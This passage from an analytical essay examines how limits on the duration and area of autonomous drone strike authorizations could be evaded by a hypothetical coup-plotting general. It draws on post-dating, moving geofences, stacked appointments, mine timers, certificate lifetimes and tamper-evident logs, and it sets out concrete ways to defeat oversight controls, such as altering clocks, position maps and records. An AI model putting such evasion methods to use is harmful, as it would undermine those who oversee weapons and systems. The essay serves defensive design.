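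Even if the general keeps his key, he needs less help under a rule that allows post-dating. Technicians can load thirty post-dated files in one visit, on a morning when the order looks routine. Without post-dating, he needs 29 more visits over the 90 days. With ten technicians who mostly refuse, his chance of getting one renewal loaded was 0.893. If they decide independently each time, his chance of getting all 29 loaded is 0.893²⁹, or about 4 per cent. In practice, a technician who has loaded one file will probably load the next, and if the same willing person comes every time, the general's chance stays near 89 per cent.

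Post-dating also weakens the protection that expiry was supposed to give against outdated orders. If an honest general signs thirty files on Monday and dies on Tuesday, his drones remain authorized for almost three months, even during a ceasefire if his successor cannot reach them by radio.

People can have honest reasons to post-date signatures. The internet's address system depends on digital signatures that trusted volunteers from around the world gather to help produce. A ceremony normally yields three months of signatures, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. In April 2020, because the pandemic made meetings risky, a smaller group signed for three quarters at once, as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records. Domain Incite (2020) reported that signature checks would have failed from July without a ceremony, and that the extra batches should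 last until the end of March 2021. The general gives much the same excuse, that he may be unable to sign later.

The organisers handed over the signatures in batches, however. Pavez (2020), the manager of the keys, announced on 16 November that the last batch had gone to Verisign, the company that uses them. If someone independent held the general's post-dated files and released each one only when it fell due, that person could stop releasing them after the general was dismissed, and would therefore be a kind of second approver.

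### A moving fence

A commander can also get around a cap on area by moving the fence at each renewal. Suppose the government leaves the capital for a city 100 km inland from the general's launch site, his drones can reach it, and no fence may have a radius above 10 km. He centres the first fence on the launch site and moves it 10 km towards the city at each 72-hour renewal. After k renewals the fence reaches 10k + 10 km from the launch site, so it touches the city at the ninth renewal, 27 days (9 × 72 hours) after the start.

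The general is chaining authorizations, with a new area field each time. It is hard to call this widening, since every fence covers the same 314 square kilometres. Someone who compares two successive files sees a fence shifted by a few kilometres, as might happen when a front line moves. To see where the fence is going, they have to put all ten on one map.

For a coup, 27 days is slow and gives the government time to notice. If fences may overlap, the general can sign ten files at once, with centres every 10 km from 0 to 90 km, and cover the whole route from the start. The corridor is at least 17 km wide up to the last centre and covers about 2,000 square kilometres, more than six times what one file allows. Limiting each weapon to one live authorization does not prevent this, because he can assign four of his forty drones to each fence, but it does mean that only four can attack at any point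 covered by a single fence.

If the army limits how far the fence can move per renewal, shortening the maximum duration can make the fence move faster, because the general renews more often. With a 24-hour maximum and the same 10 km step, the fence reaches the city after nine days instead of 27. An outer boundary that the general cannot redraw would stop the fence however fast it moved.

### Capping the number, the start dates and the overlap

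A cap on each authorization therefore limits neither total time nor total area unless the army also limits the number of authorizations, their start dates and their overlap. Once the general can no longer sign, a limit on start dates is enough to bound the lock-in time. While he can still sign, only a limit on the number stops him, and it must be a permanent total, because a monthly allowance of ten never runs out. A limit on the number is weak without one on start dates, because he could set his tenth authorization to start next year. A limit on overlap restricts how much ground he threatens at one time, but it has to cover the whole force, not each drone. Even with all these limits, ten consecutive authorizations would let him move the geofence to the city.

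The rule has an exception when the general runs out of something he cannot replace. If his drones destroy themselves when they strike, forty of them can make at most forty attacks, however many files he signs. A cap on attacks within each file does not limit the total. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes maximum-use limits among the defences for software that acts on a person's behalf, but thirty files that each permit ten attacks permit 300 altogether.

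Permission can also depend on evidence that expires. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a simulated swarm of drones and ground vehicles that begins a mission only if it has both a supervisor's authorization and a recently confirmed threat. At each tested delay of up to ten seconds between the first confirmed threat and the supervisor's decision, the swarm went ahead in all twenty runs. After a delay of twenty seconds it never did, because "an authorization cannot revive evidence that has expired". More signatures would not have helped the supervisor, who does not produce the evidence, but they would help the general, because every armoured vehicle that enters the coast road gives his drones new evidence. Such a condition would bind him only if the evidence had to come from someone who wanted him to stop.

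Shortening the expiry time from 72 hours to six would not make up for the missing caps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that people who are asked for approval too often get tired and grant broad standing permission instead. A loyal general who must sign every six hours will ask for software that signs for him, and a later plotter would inherit that software.

An American court has had to decide whether a time limit on each grant of authority also limits the total time. Federal law lets the attorney general appoint a temporary chief prosecutor for a district for 120 days. If that appointment expires, the district's judges may choose the next prosecutor. In eastern Virginia, the attorney general made such an appointment in January 2025, the judges kept the same man on in May, and after he resigned in September the attorney general appointed Lindsey Halligan. The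 government argued that the 120 days applied to each appointment, so appointees could serve indefinitely as long as the attorney general revisited the choice every 120 days.

The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2025) rejected "stacking successive 120-day appointments". The attorney general has 120 days in total, counted from the first appointment, and then the power to appoint passes to the judges. Otherwise the attorney general could keep any appointment from expiring, and the judges would never get to make one. The judge also rejected a 31 October order that gave Halligan a different post backdated to 22 September, because the attorney general had no authority to rewrite a past appointment.

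The government appealed, arguing that this reading wrongly limits the attorney general's ability to name temporary prosecutors (The Straits Times, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*, 2026). At the September 2026 hearing, its lawyer said the administration had no incentive to string appointments together. But he agreed that his reading would let an ill-intentioned executive do so (The Daily Beast, *Goon Grilled by Judges Over Trump’s Beauty Queen Prosecutor*).

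A single time limit can still fail if the next authorization is issued under another name. When John Sarcone's 120 days as temporary prosecutor in northern New York ran out, the judges there declined to keep him. The attorney general then made him a special attorney and the office's first assistant so that he could lead it for another 210 days under a different law. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled two to one that he had been serving unlawfully, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed* (2026), and the Justice Department said it would go to the Supreme Court. Similarly, when the general's allowance for coastal defence runs out, he could issue the next file as base security, for the same drones on the same road. A cap on hours of permission over that road would still apply, unlike a cap on coastal-defence files.

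## Maximum durations fixed by someone else

A ceiling is a maximum duration or area that the person issuing authorizations cannot raise, so the same limit can be a ceiling for one officer and not for another. If a general's standing orders cap every authorization at 72 hours, the cap is a ceiling for his colonels but not for him, because he can change his own orders whenever he wants.

A ceiling prevents a plotter's easiest move, writing a long expiry before anyone suspects him. Under a 72-hour ceiling, the general's Monday file would end by 06:00 on Thursday instead of running for thirty days. That is 66 hours after the government dismissed him, and he would have to send out his technicians while other units were still deciding whom to follow. The ceiling works only if he cannot get past it in the meantime, which depends largely on where the army puts it.

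### From an order to a battery

| Where the ceiling sits | What the general must do to exceed it | Whose help he needs |
|---|---|---|
| An order from his superiors | Sign a longer file | Only the technicians who already load his files |
| A law | Sign a longer file | The same technicians, who now risk prosecution |
| A setting in the planning software | Change the setting, or write the file with another program | An administrator, probably on his own staff |
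| A setting in each drone's software | Install altered software on every drone | Someone who can make the drones accept it |
| A value fixed at manufacture | Replace a part in every drone, or find drones with a longer value | Engineers with parts |
| A battery that runs out | Replace it in every drone | Technicians with a supply of the right cells |

A maximum duration set by law is harder to change than one set by order, because the general would need parliament to amend it, but it is just as easy to exceed. Under either, he can type 720 hours into the duration field and the drones will accept the file. The law makes a difference only through the people he relies on, because a technician who refuses an illegal file has a better defence than one who refuses an unusual one.

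A maximum duration in the planning software keeps a careless officer from setting too long a duration, but it does little to constrain the general, because the drones will accept a file from any program that has his key. To constrain him, the maximum has to be set in the drone, where it applies no matter who signed the file. If the drone also accepts new software only when the manufacturer has signed it, the general can't use his key to raise the maximum.

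Software updates cannot change a value built into the hardware at the factory. If replacing the part takes an engineer two hours, all forty drones need 80 hours of work, which four engineers could finish in 20. A general who began plotting only after his dismissal might still manage it before Thursday morning, and one who had been plotting since the spring would have had months. But each engineer he brings in is another person who may report him.

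A battery limits how long a drone can operate without relying on a clock, so nobody can extend the limit by stopping one. It also limits the area the drone can attack, because the drone cannot fly beyond its range. But armies routinely recharge drones, so the battery that powers the motors is a poor way to set a maximum duration. A designer would have to add a separate sealed cell that the drone needs to arm its warhead, and keep replacements out of the general's stores. Cells also drain at different rates in heat and cold, so they are better suited to backing up a timer than to ending an authorization at an exact time.

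### Mines that destroy themselves

Armies have used weapons with this kind of built-in time limit for more than forty years. Shells, aircraft or dispensers throw scatterable mines over the ground, and each mine has a timer that blows it up. In ADAM, an American system that scatters mines from artillery shells, the factory sets the timers to either 4 or 48 hours, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. All the mines in a shell have the same setting, so an officer chooses the duration by choosing the shell. No single shell gives him 72 hours, but he can fire another 48-hour shell on the second day.

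Other systems leave the choice of duration until later but still limit it to a few options. The crew of a Volcano, a dispenser that the US Army mounts on trucks and helicopters, sets the mines' duration to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days before launching them.

*Mine/Countermine Operations* (1998), the US Army's field manual FM 20-32, tied how long scatterable mines could last to the rank of the commander authorizing them. A corps commander, normally a lieutenant general, held the authority to lay these mines and could delegate it. For mines delivered by artillery or ground vehicles, he could delegate it as far down as a battalion commander if they lasted 24 hours or less, but only as far as a brigade commander if they lasted longer. The timers had no setting between 4 and 48 hours, so a battalion commander was in practice limited to 4 hours.

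The manual's 24-hour threshold is an order, because the mines have no way to detect the rank of the person who fires them, whereas the 15-day maximum is built into the weapon. The threshold restrains lieutenant colonels but not generals, because senior commanders hold the authority to exceed it and delegate it downward. An army that applied the same rule to drones would need to reserve the longest durations for ranks above any commander it wanted to constrain.

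The Modular Pack Mine System lets a commander extend the mines' active period after they are on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists, which archives military documents, describes a suitcase-shaped dispenser that weighs 73 kg and throws 21 mines up to 35 metres. The mines destroy themselves within four hours, but a soldier with a remote control can restart their clocks up to three times. Companies hold the remote controls, so a captain can make the decision.

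The field manual gives the longest total duration as about 13 hours. It told soldiers to restart the clock within three hours, and three restarts followed by a full four-hour period give 3 × 3 + 4 = 13. The Federation of American Scientists gives 16 hours, which is four full periods of four hours. That can't be right in practice because, according to its own document, the mines start to destroy themselves after 3 hours 12 minutes. Restarting the clock at that moment each time gives 3 × 3.2 + 4 = 13.6 hours.

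MOPMS therefore limits both each run of the clock and the total duration of successive runs. The general's 72-hour limit applies to each run but not to the total. Restarting the MOPMS clock also requires a radio signal, so an enemy who jams it makes the minefield expire early.

The captain can still start again with a second dispenser, whose mines also last four hours and can be restarted three times. The limit on total duration applies to each set of mines, not to the ground they cover, so how long he can block a road depends on how many dispensers he has.

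Unlike an expired mine, which is gone, an expired drone is undamaged and can be used again with a new authorization file. To impose a similar limit on drones, an army could make each one count the hours of authorization it has received since it last left the depot and reject every file after, say, 240. The general could use those hours in any pattern, but after ten days' worth he would have to send the drones back. This would constrain him only if the depot reported to someone else.

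### Thirty days and 120 days

The best-known limits on how long mines may stay active are in *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), often called Amended Protocol II. This treaty belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the UN expert group on autonomous weapons also meets. The protocol's technical annex covers anti-personnel mines that shells, rockets or aircraft deliver from a distance, and hand-placed ones outside fenced areas. Manufacturers must design these mines so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup mechanism, so that no more than one activated mine in a thousand still works after 120 days.

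Out of a thousand mines, the design may therefore leave 100 after 30 days and one after 120. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup has to stop 99 of every 100 mines that the first mechanism missed. The protocol calls the backup self-deactivation and defines it as the "irreversible exhaustion of a component", such as a battery. Manufacturers build the legal limit into the mines years before any commander receives them, and the timer and battery apply it in the field.

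The protocol is much looser about other mines. Hand-placed anti-personnel mines need no timer inside a fenced, marked area that soldiers monitor. Mines that fire fragments in a narrow arc need no fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close and keeps civilians out. The protocol does not specify whether the unit can move such a mine a few metres and begin another 72 hours.

The protocol requires vehicle mines delivered from a distance to destroy or neutralize themselves "to the extent feasible", with a backup that disables them once they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were placed. The commander decides that purpose, so this clause has the same weakness as the Pentagon's test of intentions. The protocol sets no time limit for vehicle mines that soldiers place by hand or that a ground launcher throws less than 500 metres. Only four of the 21 mines in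 a MOPMS dispenser fall under the treaty's time limits, because the other 17 are anti-tank, though all 21 have the four-hour timer. The general's drones hunt vehicles, so a drone treaty on this model might also let him choose how long they operate.

Neither the general nor his government can change the 30-day and 120-day limits alone. The convention's member states adopted them at a conference in Geneva, and 106 states have joined the amended protocol, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. Article 8 of the convention lets any member propose an amendment, but only states bound by a protocol can adopt changes to it. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice, and it stays bound until the fighting is over if it is at war when the year ends.

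A state that needed time could postpone the self-destruct rules once, when it joined the protocol, for mines it had already made. The postponement had to end within nine years of the protocol taking effect in December 1998, so the last ones ended in December 2007.

If a general seized the defence ministry and ignored the treaty, the mines in his depots would still have the timers it required. To avoid the timers, he would have to open the mines one by one or build new ones.

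### Web certificates

Web certificates have a maximum duration that now applies to almost everyone with a website. A certificate is a signed file in which a company, the certificate authority, vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular site. A browser checks the signature and dates before it trusts the site, much as a drone checks its file before it fires. The site's owner would like each certificate to last for years, but he does not choose the maximum.

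The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the maximum lifetime of website security certificates. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cut that maximum from 398 days to 47 in steps. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favour. A change needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the authorities and a majority of those cast by the browser makers, so neither side can pass a longer maximum without the other.

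The group's reasons resemble the case for expiry on a jammed drone. A certificate describes the facts on its issue date, and those facts can change, for instance when a domain gets a new owner. An authority can cancel a certificate early, but this works only if several parties act in time, and browsers cannot always check whether a certificate has been cancelled. By contrast, "certificate validity periods, and their enforcement by relying parties, are incredibly reliable".

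The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. Stanford University IT's *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations* reports that most major browsers have begun, or will soon begin, to flag sites with longer certificates as insecure. Stanford's own limit is one day below the maximum. The later steps in the table below come from Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, and the last column assumes that an owner replaces each certificate on its final day.

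| Certificate issued | Maximum life | Replacements needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 |

Site owners don't want to renew certificates by hand eight times a year. DigiCert, a certificate authority, considers automation essential at a 47-day maximum, and the CA/Browser Forum lists wider automation as a side benefit of the change. A program on the site's server requests the next certificate, proves that it controls the domain and installs the file without the owner doing anything. As the maximum duration falls, renewals become more frequent and the number of people who think about each one drops towards zero.

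The rules don't limit the number of renewals, so a site can run for decades on certificates that last 47 days. That is reasonable for websites, since owners are entitled to certificates for as long as they own their domains. The same design would let the general's planning software renew 72-hour files indefinitely. Shorter limits also require more frequent renewals, which strengthens the case for automating them.

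The same ballot also limits how long an authority can reuse a check of who controls a domain when it issues new certificates, and this limit is more useful against a plotter. The maximum was 398 days and will fall to 10 by March 2029. Suppose a domain changes hands the day after a check. Under the old limits, an authority could rely on that check 398 days later to issue a certificate valid for another 398, so the outdated information could last 796 days. Under the new limits, a 10-day-old check can support a 47-day certificate, so it can last 57 days.

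For drones, the fact to check is whether the general still holds his command, and someone outside his staff would have to check it. If whoever issues or validates his files may rely on a check up to R hours old, and no file lasts longer than T hours, a dismissed general's last authorization expires at most R + T hours after the last check he passed. With R at 24 and T at 72, that is four days. Automatic renewal would do little harm under this rule, because the software would stop getting valid files after the general failed a check.

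In 2019 the certificate authorities voted down an earlier proposal to cut the maximum to 398 days. Apple announced in 2020 that its browser would reject longer certificates anyway, and the other browser makers followed. The authorities could still sign longer certificates, but browsers would not trust them. This suggests putting a drone's maximum duration in the software that checks the file, because a defence ministry that controls that software can impose the limit even on generals who oppose it.

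### Login tickets

Kerberos, a login system, gives each renewable ticket two expiry times, one for the current ticket and one for the whole chain of renewals. The defaults in Microsoft's *Kerberos Policy* are 10 hours for a ticket and 7 days for renewing it. A worker who logs in at nine on Monday morning can renew every ten hours until nine the following Monday. Her sixteenth and last renewal gives her only eight hours.

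Once this kind of limit on a chain of renewals is reached, it stops further renewal, whether automatic or not. But a new grant restarts both time limits, and the worker can get a new grant by typing her password again.

Her request goes to a server that her employer controls. If administrators disable her account, the server stops issuing her tickets, but Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for user ticket* warns that people with disabled accounts might continue to use network services with existing tickets if the maximum is too high. Her lock-in time is whatever remains on those tickets, which is at most about ten hours at the default. The general issues his own new grants, so an army that copied both Kerberos maximums but let him sign the first file in each chain would not have stopped him.

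Neuman also specifies how a server can combine several ceilings. A user may request any end time, but the ticket ends at the earliest of that time and the limits for the user, the service and the whole site. An army could build the same rule into its drones:

expiry = the earliest of (requested end, start + maximum for the signer's rank, start + maximum for the weapon type, start + maximum for the army)

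If the general requests 90 hours, and the maximum is 96 for his rank, 48 for the weapon and 72 for the army, the drones stop after 48. In Kerberos a central server does this calculation, but a jammed drone must store the maximums and do it on board. The drone should show the technician the shortened time when he loads the file. Otherwise an honest general may believe the beaches are defended until Thursday when the permission expires on Wednesday.

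Kerberos handles disagreement between clocks in a way that would be a mistake on a weapon. A service rejects a ticket only when the ticket's end time has passed by more than the permitted difference between clocks, five minutes by default, so an expired ticket may work for a few minutes too long. That suits a file server, but a weapon should allow for clock error by stopping early, as the holders of Gray and Cheriton's leases do.

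The other mistake is to let zero mean "no limit". According to Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for user ticket renewal*, an administrator can enter any value from 0 to 99,999 days. The highest value is about 274 years, and at zero the tickets never expire. A drone should treat an empty or zero field as no permission, because otherwise the general could remove his maximum by clearing the field.

Administrators can change this limit, so someone also has to check them. The Pentagon does so on its Windows networks with security guides for each product. *Windows Server 2025 Kerberos policy user ticket renewal maximum lifetime* (STIG Viewer, 2026) requires a renewal maximum of seven days or less, to limit the time an attacker has to crack a ticket. An administrator can still set 30 days, but an inspector who checks the server will find it. The US military's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons sets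 no such maximum on how long a commander may authorize an armed drone.

### The general under siege

All these ceilings have the same drawback. A lawful general whose drones are the main obstacle to an enemy landing may be cut off in the capital for two months, with every radio jammed. If no authorization can last longer than 72 hours and he cannot renew it alone, the drones may stop defending the city because a message failed to arrive. An enemy who knows the ceiling can wait for the 72 hours to pass before attacking.

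The usual reply is that the general can ask the government for more time. This reply is stronger than it first seems, because his headquarters may be able to reach the government even when the drones can't. Technicians load the files by cable, so only the request has to travel, and it could go by buried telephone line, satellite dish or a ship at night. The Ukrainian troops who held the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol until May 2022 still had a satellite internet link while Russian forces surrounded them.

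But every request can also go wrong. Suppose the siege lasts 60 days, the government always agrees, and each request has a 0.95 probability of being delivered and answered in time. The general issues the first file himself and needs approval for the rest.

| Ceiling on each authorization | Requests needed in 60 days | Chance of unbroken cover | With two independent messengers each time | Longest lock-in if the same general is plotting and nobody renews for him |
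|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 19 | 38% | 95% | 3 days |
| 10 days | 5 | 77% | 99% | 10 days |
| 30 days | 1 | 95% | 99.8% | 30 days |

With a single messenger, the short ceiling fails the lawful general more often than not. A second messenger largely fixes this if the two routes are independent, which becomes less likely as the enemy tightens the siege. The 0.95 is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that a short ceiling is dangerous unless the army has prepared several ways to ask, in which case it is tolerable.

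A lapse also does less damage to the defence than the objection implies. The drones lose permission to choose targets alone, but the general can still use them with an operator selecting each target. Jamming rules out a radio link to the operator, but it does not affect aircraft controlled through a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind them. The general would lose range and need many more pilots, which would weaken the defence.

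An army could also let a commander renew an authorization a few times on his own, as MOPMS gives a captain three restarts. With a 72-hour authorization, for example, three renewals would give him twelve days before he had to ask, enough to cover most interruptions in communication and to try several messengers. But a general plotting a coup would get the same twelve days as one under siege, because the limit depends only on elapsed time. A country that fears invasion more than its own officers may accept that risk, but one with a history of coups probably should not.

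## Tamper-evident loading of limits

A ceiling stored in a drone constrains the general only until someone raises it, and the people who handle his drones every day work for him. If the army can't prevent them from changing a limit, it can at least make sure that someone else finds out when they do.

### Jam jars, safes and card readers

A tamper-evident object shows afterwards that somebody has interfered with it. The lid of a new jam jar has a button that pops up when the jar is first opened. Anyone can open the jar, but nobody can then pass it off as new. A tamper-resistant object, such as a safe, is hard to interfere with, although a burglar who learns the combination may leave no trace. A tamper-responsive object reacts to interference. The card reader in a shop, for example, erases its secret keys and stops working if somebody opens the case.

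A drone can combine all these protections. If it erased its keys whenever someone opened its casing, the general's engineers could not replace the part that holds the ceiling without disarming the weapon. But a shell fragment or a clumsy repair could also erase the keys and disarm the drone during a real invasion. The Pentagon's directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms to stop unauthorized parties, but the general's technicians are authorized to handle the drones.

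Someone independent of the people who could break a seal also has to check it. The button on the jar protects a shopper because he can check it after other people have handled the jar. The general's staff store, load and inspect the drones, so if one of them breaks a seal, only that person's colleagues will see it.

### A load that leaves a trace

Suppose the army has built a 72-hour ceiling into the general's forty drones and wants someone outside his command to see every authorization he loads. Each load could go through six steps.

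1. The general's staff write the authorization and give it the next number in his series, say 118. He signs it, so nobody can alter a field afterwards without making the signature invalid.
2. His headquarters sends the file by telephone line or satellite to a recorder, an office outside his command. The recorder accepts every file that carries his signature, whether or not it likes the contents. It keeps a copy and returns a signed receipt showing when the file arrived.
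3. A technician takes the file and the receipt to the launch boxes. Each drone checks the receipt, then checks the general's signature against a list of commanders that the defence ministry has signed.
4. The drone compares the duration and area with its ceiling. It also rejects any file whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted.
5. The drone writes the load into a record in its own memory that the general's staff cannot edit, with the time, the technician's identity and a fingerprint of the file.
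6. An officer outside the general's command reads the recorder's copies, and compares them with the drones' own records when the drones return to the depot.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from data and that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each entry in the drone's record also includes the hash of the entry before it, so if anyone removes or rewrites an entry, the hash in the next one no longer matches.

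The file numbers stop the general from reusing an old file. Suppose file 118 covers the beaches and the roads into the capital. On Tuesday his superiors tell him to leave out the roads, and he loads file 119. File 118 still has a valid signature and does not expire for another two days, so without the number check he could load it again on Wednesday.

The receipts guard against post-dated files because a drone can read the recorder's time on the receipt and reject any file that starts more than 24 hours later. To load thirty consecutive files in one visit, the general would have to send them all to the recorder at once, and the drones would reject nearly all of them.

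The record should also include the hash of the drone's target profile, because the commander's staff could loosen the profile without changing the limits file. A new hash shows that the profile has changed but not whether it is looser, so anyone reviewing the record should ask for a copy and test it on pictures of police trucks.

The general can defeat parts of this arrangement if he controls any of the things it depends on.

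| What the general controls | What he can do | What evidence remains |
|---|---|---|
| The list of commanders | Add a key in an invented officer's name | The recorder's copy, signed with a key the ministry never issued |
| The ceiling | Load a 720-hour file | The recorder's copy, which gives the duration |
| The drone's count of file numbers | Reload an older, wider file | Two loads with the same number in the drone's record |
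| The recorder's signing key | Write his own receipts for files nobody else has seen | The drone's record, once it reaches the depot |
| The drone's record | Delete loads | The recorder's copies, which no longer match |
| The reader | Load what he likes | Copies that nobody opens |
| The clock | Make one file last indefinitely | None until someone checks the clock |
| The position estimate | Move the geofence | None in the files, only the site of an attack |

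The recorder and the drone's own record can be checked against each other, so the commander has to control both to hide that limits were loaded. The sequence has no such check on the clock or the position estimate.

### Trusted time and position

If the general's staff stop the drones' clocks on Wednesday, the drones stay active past Thursday without his having to send the recorder another file. An officer reading the copies would conclude that the drones had stood down on Thursday. The record is then worse than no record, because the government would send its column along the coast road believing that the drones were inactive.

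The army can prevent this fairly cheaply, because a drone can keep its own time during a siege. A quartz clock that gains or loses 20 parts in a million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, or about five seconds in 72 hours and two and a half minutes in 90 days. The depot could set the clock, seal it inside the drone with its own battery, and have the drone accept only corrections the depot has signed. If the clock battery dies, the drone should treat its authorization as expired. The drone can also compare its clock with the time on the newest receipt, since a clock that reads earlier than that is running slow, but a general can avoid this check by loading no new files.

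Position is harder, because a drone has to keep measuring it. It cannot rely on satellite navigation alone, because an enemy can jam the signal and the general's own signals unit can imitate it. The drone could instead track its movements with motion sensors, whose errors grow with time, and correct them by matching its camera view against a stored map. But if the general's staff load a map whose coordinates are off by 30 km, the drone will recognise the roads correctly and still apply the geofence in the wrong place. The map and the drone's assumed take-off position therefore both need signatures from outside his command.

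Sealing these sources stops soldiers from adjusting them, even when they have good reason to. A unit that moves its launch boxes at night under fire, for example, would need to enter a new starting position itself. The army could allow this and have the drone log each change. The general's staff could still shift the fence, but the log would record it.

### Sealed records of attacks

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) sketched a way for outsiders to check sealed weapons records. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other scholars that wants limits on military robots, and had in mind a treaty requiring a person to select every target. Inspectors could hardly prove that a weapon's software lacked an autonomous mode, so Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking, after an attack, that a human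 had ordered it.

The operator's console would record what he saw, a video of his hands on the controls, his commands, and codes that identify him and the responsible commander. Those codes might be stored in physical keys that the two people guard and that the weapon needs to work. The state would keep this record. A device on the console, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box" because its design would be public, would store only a hash of the record and the time of the command. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes on visits and keep them. If an attack later looked suspicious, the state would hand over its record, and an altered record would not match its hash.

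A second glass box on the weapon would log each shot and store the console's hash, received over the data link. An inspector could then see whether the command came before the shot and whether that weapon was in contact with that console.

This last check does not work for a jammed drone, which has no contact with a console when it fires, so the army would have to seal the authorization at loading, as in the six steps. The treaty organisation would also learn nothing from the hashes themselves, which Gubrud and Altmann describe as "strings of gibberish". This protects a state's tactics but makes the scheme useless as a warning, since nobody can see from a hash that the general has extended the geofence to the roads into the capital. To notice a plot, an outside reader needs the actual files, and the army has to trust that reader with the location of its defences.

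The scheme also leaves the full record with the state, so the general would hold it after a coup. He could not forge it, but he could destroy it. The inspectors could then prove that something had happened at 14:05 on Wednesday, but not what.

Gubrud and Altmann call their scheme a conceptual sketch. Their paper *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* defends its purpose. It argues that proof of use after the fact, combined with inspections and ordinary intelligence work, should be enough to deter a state, because no government would risk exposure for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". This is plausible for a government that expects to deal with the same treaty partners for decades. But the general would be risking exposure for control of the country, and if he won, he would appoint the people who would investigate him.

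No treaty organisation exists to hold the hashes, and none is likely soon. Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief* reports that the expert group's new mandate from Geneva requires consensus, and that Washington had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. An army worried about its own generals can appoint a recorder at home without waiting for a treaty.

### Cipher keys

Armies already load secret cipher keys with fixed periods of use into radios that commanders rely on every day. Two radios can communicate securely only if they hold the same key. The US government's public glossary of security terms, CNSSI 4009, calls the time a key stays in force its cryptoperiod. In the glossary, a "controlling authority" manages each network's keys. This authority can replace a key early if it thinks an enemy has a copy.

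Units traditionally received their keys from a central source, on punched paper tape in sealed plastic canisters. A soldier could pull out the day's segment but not push it back, so the next person who looked could see it was missing. The glossary also describes central offices that track who holds which key material. For some keys it describes two-person integrity, a rule that nobody may handle the material without a second authorized person able to spot a wrong step.

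A battalion commander does not choose how long his battalion's radio keys last, and he has trouble ignoring a key change because other units follow the schedule. If he keeps Monday's key on Tuesday, his radios can no longer talk to units that have switched to the new one.

That pressure disappears when everyone on the network wants to keep the old key. If a whole plotting brigade stays on Monday's key, its radios still work with each other. The general and his drones are in this position, because the drones only have to accept files from him and nobody else's equipment stops working when he goes past the expiry time. The controlling authority for a small network can also be a commander in the field, and some headquarters can generate radio keys locally. The system of accounting for radio keys could still be useful for drones. A central office that knows which keys each unit holds, and expects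 the unit to account for them on fixed dates, is alerted when a report doesn't arrive.

### Public logs of web certificates

The most developed system of this kind is for web certificates, the signed files that confirm a website's identity. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, produced a false certificate for Google's sites. Somebody used it against people in Iran for weeks before a user reported a browser warning. DigiNotar's records did not help Google, which had no way to see them.

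Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, published as an internet specification in 2013. An authority sends each new certificate to public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours, and the major browsers now reject certificates that lack such promises. A log's operator cannot quietly delete an entry, because the log regularly publishes a hash of its entire contents, and anyone can check that today's log contains every entry from yesterday's. The logs accept certificates without checking whether they are proper, so that a site's owner can find false ones.

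In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com, valid for one day, that it had never requested. Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had issued it, and Symantec said it came from an internal test. Symantec investigated and reported 23 such test certificates. Google's staff found more in the logs in a few minutes, and Symantec then admitted to another 164, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google required Symantec to log all its certificates, and in 2018 Chrome stopped trusting any from Symantec's old system.

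Google could do this because it read the logs and also made the browser. The owner of a small site who found a false certificate would have had to persuade either the authority to cancel it or a browser maker to act.

A later case shows that unauthorised certificates can go unnoticed in public logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. They were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after outsiders had noticed and a year and a half after the first was issued. Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring had failed, partly because it produced so many alerts that staff had not switched it on everywhere. The company found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

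Drone authorizations could not go into a public log, because an enemy would read it. The log would have to be secret, with only a few cleared readers. An outsider could then not catch a problem that the responsible people had missed, as one luckily did for Cloudflare.

### The Senate's draft and the Pentagon's monitors

On 10 June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy bill. The draft would require autonomous weapons to "maintain records of target selection data and logic", as Liang (2026) puts it in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also require ways for operators to intervene, and a central store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

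Such records would help investigators find out why a drone mistook a bus for a tank. They would do less to expose a plot, because the drone's selection data would show only that three armoured vehicles matched the profile inside the permitted area. The useful evidence is who signed the authorization and how it differs from the previous one. The attack would also be missing from the store of incidents, since a drone that destroys what the general wanted destroyed has neither failed nor behaved in an unintended way. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House of Representatives' version of the bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. That programme would omit such an attack for the same reason.

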